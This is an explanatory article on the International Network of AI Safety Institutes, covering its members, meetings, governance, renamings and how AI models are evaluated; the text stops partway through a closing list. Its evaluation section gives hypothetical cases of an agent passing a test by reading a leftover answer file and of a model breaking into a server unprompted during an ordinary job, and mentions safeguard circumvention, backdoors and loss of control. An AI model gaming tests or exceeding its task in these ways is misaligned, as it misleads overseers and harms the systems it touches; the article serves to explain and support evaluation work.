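# The International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes and the Measurement Science of AI

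## What AI safety institutes do and how AI models are tested

AI safety institutes are technical bodies that governments have set up to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and advise on its risks. Much of their work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text and then write text. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which they launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Some members are called centres or offices, but "institute" commonly refers to them all.

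The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describe themselves in its mission statement (2024) as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways of reducing those risks. Most members do not license models or forbid their release.

### Why governments began to test AI

The first institutes came out of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK and the US both announced plans for institutes there, according to The Logic. The UK founded its institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), that same month. UK AISI claims on its website to be the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

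The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the new name does not imply that the center works only on AI smarter than people.

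Companies already test the AI models they build, but a government institute gives officials evidence that does not come from the seller. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* draws a comparison with car safety. The US road safety regulator crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. By contrast, the government has largely trusted the AI industry to police itself, according to the same report.

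Canada's reasons were similar. When it opened its institute in November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) cited disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as possible misuses of AI. *Question Period Note* (2025), a later briefing for ministers from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, put more weight on public trust. The ministry thought people would not trust AI without assurances that it was safe.

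Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. Testers need to know what real help with a chemical weapon would look like to judge whether a model gives it, and some of that knowledge is secret. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from across the government taking part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

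The comparison with cars does not hold for legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The US center also works through voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but their source is the annual report of the institute's own ministry.

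### The ten members

The members differ a good deal in size and in what they do. The Associated Press reported that the US center was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Canada gave its institute CA$50 million over five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, which is also the source for the founding dates of the French and EU bodies. The table gives the members' names as of the second half of 2026. "By 2024" means the member took part in the Network's launch in November 2024. The Network lists Japan, Kenya and the Republic of Korea by country, without naming their bodies.

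| Member | Body and host | Founded | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute; Department of Industry, Science and Resources | by 2026 | Contributes to testing guidance |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute; Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | Tests models, funds research |
| European Union | EU AI Office; European Commission | 2024 | Regulates |
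| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA); French government | 2025 | Evaluates AI, publishes guidance |
| Japan | AI safety institute or government-mandated office | by 2024 | Takes part in the Network's work |
| Kenya | AI safety institute or government-mandated office | by 2024 | Takes part in the Network's work |
| Republic of Korea | AI safety institute or government-mandated office | by 2024 | Takes part in the Network's work |
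| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | by 2024 | Publishes on testing whole systems |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI); Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 | Tests models, coordinates the Network |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI); NIST, Department of Commerce | 2023 | Tests models, helps industry write voluntary standards |

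Unlike the other institutes, the EU AI Office enforces a law. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose models (models that can serve many different uses) in the European Union. The Commission can demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models and impose fines. A developer can decline to answer UK AISI's questions, but it can't refuse the Commission's if it wants to sell in the EU. Test results also carry more weight in the EU because they can become evidence in a legal case, which gives the company good reason to challenge the testing method.

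### Evaluations, benchmarks and judges

An evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives to an AI model or system, and a rule for scoring what it does. The tasks may be exam questions, requests for advice, broken software to repair, or conversations in which a user tries to extract something dangerous. Without a scoring rule, the tasks are only a demonstration, and testers cannot use them to judge whether the next model is better or worse.

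A benchmark is a fixed evaluation that testers reuse to compare models by their scores. Such comparisons make up much of what the institutes publish. For example, the AI Security Institute measured several models' skill at cyber tasks and found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers.) The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, and testers needed more than one score to see that it was narrowing.

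Many evaluations are automated. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines automated evaluations as tests that use repeatable methods and score each item without direct human judgement. Often a second language model, called an LLM judge, does the scoring. It reads the question, the answer and marking instructions, then returns a grade. A judge can mark thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few dozen, but it can make mistakes, which affect the final score unless somebody checks the grades.

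### One item from prompt to percentage

Suppose an institute wants to score a model on everyday arithmetic and writes 200 short problems. One reads: "A pump adds 12 litres of water a minute to an empty 300-litre tank. The tank leaks 2 litres a minute. How long does it take to fill?" The tank gains 10 litres a minute, so the tester stores the problem with a reference answer of 30 minutes.

The test software then builds the prompt, which is the text the model receives. It may put an instruction in front of the problem, such as a request to reason step by step or to answer in one line. The tester also chooses settings, such as the maximum length of the answer and how much randomness the model may use in choosing its words. The instruction and the settings can all change the answer.

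The model replies, "The tank gains 10 litres a minute, so it is full after half an hour." This is correct, but the simplest scoring rule, which searches for the words "30 minutes", gives it 0. An LLM judge that compares the meaning of the reply with the reference answer would probably give it 1.

The software repeats these steps for every problem and takes the average. If *s*ᵢ is the score on problem *i* and there are *N* problems, then

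score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

If the judge marks 150 of the 200 answers correct, the institute reports 75%. If 12 of those 150 are in an unexpected form, like "half an hour", and the word search accepts only the other 138, the institute would report 69%. The model and its answers are the same in both cases, so the six-percentage-point difference comes from the marking alone.

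The tester could avoid the need for a judge by offering four possible answers and asking the model to pick a letter, which software can mark. But a model that guesses at random will get about 25% right, so a score of 30% means very little, while 30% on the open questions would mean that the model had solved 60 problems.

Because a model may generate its wording partly at random, it can solve the tank problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A careful tester might give it the problem five times. If four attempts succeed, the item contributes 0.8 to the sum instead of 0 or 1.

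The 75% is therefore the share of these problems that this model solved with this prompt, these settings and this way of marking. Whether it also measures "everyday arithmetic" depends on whether the 200 problems represent that ability well. This is a question of construct validity, and running the test more carefully will not answer it.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The tank problem tests capability, which is what a model can do when someone asks it to and gives it a fair chance. The institutes worry most about capabilities that could cause serious harm. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the US center will focus on.

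Propensity, unlike capability, is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for the behaviour. To test whether a model can break into a poorly protected server, an evaluator tells it to break into a practice server and counts the successes. To test its propensity to do so, the evaluator gives it an ordinary job, such as repairing a web page, leaves a vulnerable server within reach, and watches whether it breaks in anyway. Results on the two tests can differ, since a very capable model may never break in unprompted and a less capable one may try every time and fail.

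A low percentage means something different when a test measures how often a model misbehaves rather than how skilled it is. A model that solves 1% of hard break-in tasks is a poor hacker, but one that attempts an unrequested break-in during 1% of ordinary jobs would make 10,000 attempts in a million jobs if it behaved in use as it did in the test. That is a big assumption, because the tester invented the jobs and real ones may look quite different.

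Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers check whether these measures work when a user makes a forbidden request, including when the user disguises the request or splits it into harmless-looking parts. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the British AI minister said one purpose of UK AISI's work on the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was to test their safeguards.

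Safeguards can distort a capability test. A model that refuses every question about dangerous chemistry will score zero on a chemistry evaluation, even though it may still contain knowledge that someone could extract by getting around the refusals. For this reason, developers often give the US center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can then measure capability on these versions and test the safeguards on the protected ones.

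Other methods fit the pattern of item, answer and score less neatly. In red-team testing, people act as attackers and look for failures that no fixed list of questions would cover. In a human uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI model and compare their success at a task with that of people without access. Such a study comes closer to measuring what governments care about, which is how much a model would add to what a malicious person could already do, but it requires volunteers, supervision and time. The Network's first guidance document covers only automated tests like those described above, and leaves out red-team testing, human uplift studies and tests of propensity.

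### Models, systems and agents

People usually use an AI model as part of a system, which also includes everything around the model, such as standing instructions, filters, documents it can search, tools it can operate and a user interface. A bank's help desk might combine a model from an outside supplier with the bank's own rules, its customer records and a tool for issuing refunds. Testing the model alone could show that it understands the refund rules, but not that the help desk sends the money to the right account, because that depends just as much on the records and the tool.

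An AI system can be safer or less safe than the model it uses. A filter may catch a harmful answer from the model, but access to email or a payment tool may turn a harmless error into an expensive one. The institutes that test models before release often cannot examine the finished product, because other companies have not built it yet.

Singapore's institute has taken up this problem in an essay on how to test systems. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the essay's advice, which is to work out which risks matter for the system, build a realistic test environment, choose representative data, and combine fixed rules, LLM judges and human markers. The Singaporean evaluators also want to measure how a system reached its result, not just the result itself.

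That last request matters most for agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. It takes a step, looks at the result and chooses the next step. Suppose a tester gives an agent the leaking tank, a control panel and the job of switching off the pump when the tank is full. A simple scoring rule would check whether the pump stopped at 30 minutes. The agent might have worked out the time, or it might have found the reference answer in a file that the tester forgot to remove. Either way, the pump stops at the right moment and the run scores 1. The tester can tell the two runs apart only by reading the transcript, which is the full record of a run with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings.

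## How the institutes formed a network and how it works

Governments first linked their institutes in pairs. In April 2024 the US and the UK signed a memorandum of understanding on close cooperation between their institutes, and the US began a dialogue with the EU AI Office about developing evaluation tools together, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). CSIS is a Washington think tank, and Microsoft funded the report. The UK made similar arrangements with Canada and France. Ten members would need 45 such agreements to connect every pair, and each pair could still test in its own way.

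### The Seoul Statement

Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024) on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The leaders declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network that would speed up the science of AI safety. They also wanted the institutes' technical methods to be interoperable, so that one institute could use another's tests or understand its results.

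The leaders said that, towards this, they "may" exchange or jointly create evaluations and data sets, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, and track harm from AI. They agreed that a network should exist and what its subject should be, but their statement did not specify who would join, lead or fund it. Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, nevertheless announced the Network's creation in Seoul, six months before its members first met.

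The list of members changed in those six months. When Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the first meeting in September 2024, Kenya had joined the list, and Germany and Italy were no longer on it.

### The launch in San Francisco

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted a meeting of the members in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the US institute became the first chair. AI developers, academics and civil society groups also took part, and the hosts invited scientists from governments outside the Network, according to the American fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024).

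Donors pledged more than $11 million alongside the launch, mainly for research on the risks of synthetic content, which is text, images, sound and video that AI generates. The US development agency USAID offered $3.8 million, the Republic of Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The rest came from two philanthropic organisations and a fund supported by AI developers and philanthropies. The pledges total a little over $11 million only if one counts a single year of the Korean and Australian money. No donor offered money to run the Network.

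The members also agreed that risk assessments of advanced AI should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These principles are too general to tell testers what to do, and the members planned to ask the experts in San Francisco how to put them into practice. They had made more progress on testing, where the US, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a first joint exercise.

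The main outcome of the launch was the mission statement, in which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes set out four areas of work. The table lists each plan with the wording that limits it.

| Area | What the members planned | How they limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Share "the most relevant results, as appropriate" |
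| Testing | Work towards common best practices for testing | Joint tests and the sharing of national results are things this "may include" |
| Guidance | Develop shared approaches, for example to interpreting tests | "Where appropriate" |
| Inclusion | Share information and technical tools with countries at every level of development | "Where appropriate" |

A member can keep an alarming test result to itself without breaking any of these promises. The members did not promise to test particular models, accept one another's results, or act when a test reveals a danger. They also said they would work "in line with our mandates", so each institute can still do only what its own government allows.

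The caution had practical reasons. Shortly before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that companies might stop giving an institute access to their models if they knew it would share the results. Some results also bear on national security. For example, a government may not want to show nine others its evaluation of how well a model assists with cyberattacks.

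### The meetings since the launch

Under the San Francisco agenda, the next deadline was the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the members planned a broader joint test in time for it. The institutes' directors met again in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading academic conferences. The Australian Department of Industry lists nine members as present, but not Kenya, and gives no reason for the omission.

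In Vancouver the members published a research agenda on managing the risks of AI-generated content. Australia and Canada had led the writing. Singapore and the UK published the findings of a third joint test, this time of AI agents. Singapore had led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK had led the part on cybersecurity. Australia contributed to both parts, but much of its technical work came from outside the department, including a university institute and a security company.

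The next meeting took place in San Diego in December 2025, alongside another AI research conference, NeurIPS. The members confirmed the Network's current name there, which no longer includes the word "safety", and the UK became Network Coordinator. The discussions also contributed to a list of points the members agreed on about evaluation, published in February 2026.

In the same month, the members were due to meet at the India AI Impact Summit. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), they planned to compare what they had learned, try out their approaches on real uses of AI and agree on priorities for the next phase. No member seems to have published an account of the meeting, so it is unclear what they decided or whether it went ahead as planned.

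The meeting in Seoul in July 2026, again beside ICML, is better documented. It coincided with the completion of the Network's first guidance document, and three members wrote papers on questions the San Diego discussions had left open. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about what to test first when money and time are short. The AI Security Institute said the members would next work on further best practices, with particular attention to what agents can do. By November 2026 they had apparently not announced a later meeting, a new member or a change of coordinator.

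Before the network launched, CSIS recommended that members meet about every six months to keep up momentum. They have roughly kept to that schedule, and since the San Francisco meeting they have always met alongside another event. This is cheap and puts government testers in the same city as the researchers whose methods they use.

### Who runs the Network

The Network's two founding texts express intentions. Neither is a treaty, so a member that ignored them would not be breaking an international obligation. In 2024, Adan and colleagues, writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thought it was better to regard the Network as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body.

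The network also had no secretariat at that time. The British and American institutes organised the meetings and circulated information, with help from departments such as the US State Department. Each government paid for its own part. The members have not announced a secretariat or a common budget since, so the work still seems to depend on institutes that can spare the staff. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* points out that large differences in funding may affect how much influence each institute has.

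As coordinator, UK AISI does some of what a secretariat would do. It said it would lead the work of turning members' discussions into detailed written guidance, and it has published accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, said in the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) that the institute would focus on helping partners develop rigorous and practical ways of testing. The British announcements do not mention any power to give other institutes orders or spend their money.

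The British government did not say whether the coordinator replaced the American chair or the US had already given up that post. UK AISI described itself as coordinator "in 2026", which could mean a one-year term, but the members have not explained how they choose a coordinator or when the next one takes over. The US stayed in the Network after the change, and NIST announced the list of agreed points on its own website in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

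The members have not published a voting rule either. Before the San Francisco meeting, NIST said members would discuss governance, structure and the timing of meetings, but no public document seems to give the outcome. CSIS described the network's practice in 2024 as consensus or opt-in "by default", because the Seoul Statement specified no other method. Under consensus, a single objection can stop a proposal, while opt-in lets the members who support it go ahead without the others. The division of work in Vancouver and Seoul looks more like opt-in, since two or three members led each project, though the members have not said how they assign these tasks.

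Governments can also cooperate outside the Network. On 8 July 2026 the Canadian and Korean institutes signed a memorandum under which they will exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations and consult each other regularly. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) lists much the same subjects as the Network's mission statement. The two institutes evidently saw a use for a direct agreement even though both already belong to the Network.

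### Who is outside, and why

Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for deciding who could join, and the members have apparently not published one since. The ten members were not simply the signatories of the Seoul Statement, since Germany and Italy signed it but did not become members in their own right, while Kenya became a member without signing. Members did not need to have their own institute either. CSIS noted in October 2024 that Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would set one up. The Seoul signatories had spoken of a network among "key partners", and most likely a few governments simply chose whom to invite.

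Germany and Italy take part indirectly through the European Union's membership, although France, which is also in the EU, has its own seat. Germany may soon have a stronger claim to one, because it formally decided on 8 June 2026 to create its own institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The institute is to work with international partners on common standards, but the government still has to settle much of what the institute will be able to do, according to Wählisch (2026) in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. In September, four cities were competing to host it.

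India's absence is harder to explain. Its government backed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which a larger group of ministers adopted the day after the Statement of Intent. Kenya, which was in the same position, became a member. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* counts India among a second wave of countries with emerging institutes, along with Brazil and Israel, which are also not members. India then hosted the summit at which the Network planned to meet. Neither India nor the Network's members appear to have publicly explained why India is not a member.

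The members have not officially explained China's absence either, but the political reasons are easier to see. China joined neither of the two Seoul statements. TIME reported that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, told the San Francisco meeting in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". Adan and colleagues mention American worries that China would misuse AI. They also note that China had no official national institute at the time, although several Chinese organisations did similar work. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, had built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models.

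### Proposals for a firmer structure

Adan and colleagues wanted to replace the informal arrangement with three tiers of membership. Core members would be those with established institutes, and they would vote on decisions and lead working groups. Associate members, whose governments were only beginning to work on AI safety, would join working groups and see some of the shared material but have no vote. Observers, which could include companies, universities and international organisations, would contribute to particular projects. A small secretariat would coordinate the network, probably with permanent seats for the US and the UK and one to three seats that rotated among the other core members. Governments might fund it voluntarily at first and later by a formula, such as one based on the size of their economies.

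The tiers were partly a way to handle China's participation. China could join as an associate, or Chinese scientists and laboratories could join as observers without their government. The three authors admitted that a formal ranking might offend countries that expected a higher rank. They also advised against sharing unreleased models across the whole Network, because companies have reason to cooperate with their home governments, and the Network cannot put the same pressure on them.

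CSIS preferred to give more say to members that contributed more money, staff and expertise, and expected this to reward the US and the UK. That may be a fair way to fund common work, but CSIS also argued openly that the US should use the Network to extend its leadership in AI governance, and a smaller member might reasonably want a rule proposed by someone with less stake in the result. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argued for a central secretariat to align the members' work.

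These plans all depend on how large the Network should be. CSIS thought it should be open to more countries but feared a big group would lose its speed and ability to agree. It proposed that applicants show a minimum level of expertise before joining, and that other countries cooperate through bodies such as the OECD or the G20. Adan and colleagues suggested that only institutes with existing intelligence-sharing ties and secure systems should exchange methods for testing national security risks. A leaked method for getting dangerous chemistry information from a model could help the people the tests are meant to guard against.

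The first argument for a wider group is that AI models and their risks cross borders. If ten governments agree on a good test, it still will not reach a developer in an eleventh country that has never heard of it. TIME reported that on the day the San Francisco meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. More members could also bring more money, and CSIS accepted that developing countries might notice risks that the existing members had missed.

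Much of this disagreement goes away when the different kinds of shared material are considered separately. Members can share advice on marking answers, evaluation software and definitions of an AI incident with almost anyone, but not attack methods or access to unreleased models. They already follow this division to some extent, publishing their guidance and leaving more sensitive exchanges to bilateral agreements between governments. Countries outside the Network can therefore read the guidance but have no part in writing it.

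Countries without the means for their own institute might share one with their neighbours, an idea experts discussed at a workshop summarised in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*. Others would connect the Network to bodies with wider membership. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, proposed that the Network advise international standards bodies and open channels to the United Nations. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to link the institutes with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that all 193 member states established. She argues that the link would give more of the world a say in what testers measure and how.

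On 21 September 2026 the leaders of about 20 countries and the EU called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations* names Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore among the supporters. Counting the EU, at least five of the Network's ten members therefore want to explore a body with tasks the Network does not have. Neither the US nor China signed, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Three weeks later about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber skills and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's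 *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

In November 2026, Canada and France also signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten AI companies. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The Network's mission statement, by contrast, places no requirements on companies. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, and it is not yet clear how anyone would enforce it.

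## Why "safety" left the names and what changed in the work

Between February 2025 and May 2026, the British institute, the American institute, the Network and a NIST research consortium dropped the word "safety" from their names. They gave different reasons, and some changed their work more than others. The British institute turned to security and the American one to standards and innovation. Only the Network and the consortium named measurement as their new emphasis.

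Australia, Canada and Singapore kept "safety" in their institutes' names. France's institute, INESIA, never had the word in its name. It opened on 31 January 2025, two weeks before the first of the four name changes, with "evaluation" and "security" in its name. According to LNE (2025), a French testing laboratory that takes part in INESIA, the institute evaluates the reliability and performance of AI models, works on securing advanced models, and supports regulation. LNE still described France as joining a network of "AI Safety Institutes".

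### The British institute and security

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the first name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

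The government also said that the institute, which tests the most advanced models, would not cover bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with those matters in other ways. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports work against bias and discrimination.

"Safety" had been a broader term that also covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society, according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. The headline makes the new remit sound narrower than it is, because the remit includes weapons, fraud and child abuse, which are not cybersecurity in the usual sense.

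The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute was also to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on scientific knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He said the UK would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

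The institute kept working on the risk that AI systems escape human control, although "security" usually brings to mind a human attacker. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle called the loss of control over advanced AI catastrophic and said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. He also reported that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get around its safeguards.

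Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and said in a written statement to Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said much the same. These statements are hard to reconcile with the creation of a new team and the explicit exclusion of bias from the institute's work. The government did not name any project it was closing, so perhaps the institute had done so little on bias that excluding it changed almost nothing.

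The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop and test ways to reduce them. Its mission statement contains neither "safety" nor "security". The institute has also moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government.

### The American institute and innovation

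US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the second change on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He said CAISI would still ensure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

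Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick wanted companies to meet national security standards without being limited by them. Lutnick most likely objected to compulsory rules, not to testing, since CAISI was to work through voluntary agreements.

The American institute's original task was broad. In November 2023, NIST (2023) announced plans for the institute to work with other agencies to evaluate the "capabilities, limitations, risks and impacts" of AI. The institute would also share best practices with allied countries and align its evaluations with theirs.

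CAISI kept the testing, the guidelines and the contacts with developers, but its evaluations were now to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as chemical weapons. Its list of tasks omits the wider "impacts" of AI. It also omits the loss of human control, which Kyle had kept, although the words "such as" leave room for it.

Several of the new tasks concern competition with other countries. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, follow the spread of foreign AI, and assess who was ahead. It was also to check adversaries' systems for backdoors, hidden features that let someone trigger harmful behaviour later. It would defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and help secure US "dominance" of international AI standards. In 2023 NIST had mentioned sharing methods with allies but none of these aims,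 though an institute can do both.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie has the better case on the daily work, since CAISI went on testing models, but Carvao was closer on what the government wanted from that work.

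The centre's later change to CAISSI is simpler to explain. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, President Trump signed an order in late September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and in documents other than laws. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts regard the term as more aspirational than accurate.

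### The Network and measurement

UK AISI announced the Network's new name on 8 December 2025, a few days after the San Diego meeting. According to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), the institute described the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, with an emphasis on developing methods of testing together. The next day, the UK Government added that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. It also said that public trust was vital to the adoption of AI, and that adoption would bring jobs and business opportunities.

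Neither statement explains what was wrong with the old name. At the launch in November 2024, NIST had described the Network as an effort "to advance the science of AI safety". The members therefore already thought of their work as science, and they changed what that science was about. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) groups the name change with earlier ones.

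The list AISI published for the members in February 2026 is the best evidence of what they now want to do. It contains eight points they agreed on and five questions they left open. The table explains the eight points.

| Point of agreement | What an evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what the evaluation is for before designing it, and say so in the report |
| Transparency and reproducibility | Explain methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the test |
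| Settings that suit the purpose | Decide whether to test the model at its best or as people would normally use it, and set it up to match |
| Quality assurance | Check the design and the results for serious faults, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation on its own, including what testers did to bring out the model's full ability |
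| Understandable findings | State the main results so that policymakers can follow them, while keeping the technical detail |
| Validity | Say how uncertain the results are, and make the test conditions resemble real use |
| Languages and cultures | Consider whether performance and safeguards hold up in different languages and cultural settings |

The new list deals almost entirely with testing and guidance, two of the four areas in the 2024 mission statement. The members became much more definite on these subjects. In 2024 they cautiously wrote "may include", but in the new list they wrote that evaluators "should" report uncertainty and read transcripts, though the points are still not binding.

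None of the eight points covers research on the risks themselves. Inclusion remains only in the last point, where it means something different. The members had promised to share information and tools with poorer countries, but the new point is about how a test treats different languages. An institute could follow it by translating its questions into Swahili without speaking to a tester in Kenya.

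This comparison is limited because the first text set out the Network's purpose, while the second summarized discussions about evaluation. The members called their list "not exhaustive" and do not appear to have withdrawn or replaced the mission statement. They may still care about risk research and inclusion, but they have said less about these topics.

The members and the companies they consulted left five questions open, including whether evaluations should use a risk model, a theory of how the thing a test measures could lead to harm in the real world. For a test of persuasive writing, a risk model might trace how a convincing email could lead a pensioner to lose their savings. Some evaluators use risk models because they tie a test to a specific danger. Other participants pointed out that not every evaluation measures risk, and that a public benchmark may only record how well a model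 performs.

A second question was what to test first, because no institute has the money, staff or time to test everything. The members also considered how much to publish, because a full account of a test lets others check it but may help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. They thought standard report templates could be useful but could not agree how flexible to make them. They agreed that testers should examine whole AI systems as well as models, but did not agree on how.

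### The consortium and adoption

NIST created the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 so that companies, universities and other organisations could contribute to US work on testing. It grew to more than 280 members. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and said it would concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption", including the use of US-made AI.

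The new name does not mention measurement, and measurement was not a new task. In the founding text of 2023, the *Federal Register Notice*, NIST had already asked the members to help establish "a new measurement science". The techniques and metrics were to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". NIST (2026) used nearly the same sentence when it announced the change, but removed "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy", so that the techniques and metrics were to promote "the development and use of AI".

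NIST also cited different authorities. In 2023 it cited President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In 2026 it cited President Trump's order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to FedScoop, the plan had recommended the consortium's new direction, and the change continued a trend away from safety.

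The planned work is less of a break than the wording suggests. NIST set up six task groups. One will write early drafts of testing standards for industry bodies to take further, and another will prepare templates for documenting data, models and systems. A third will look for gaps in evaluation science. The remaining three all deal with risk in some form:

- One will develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
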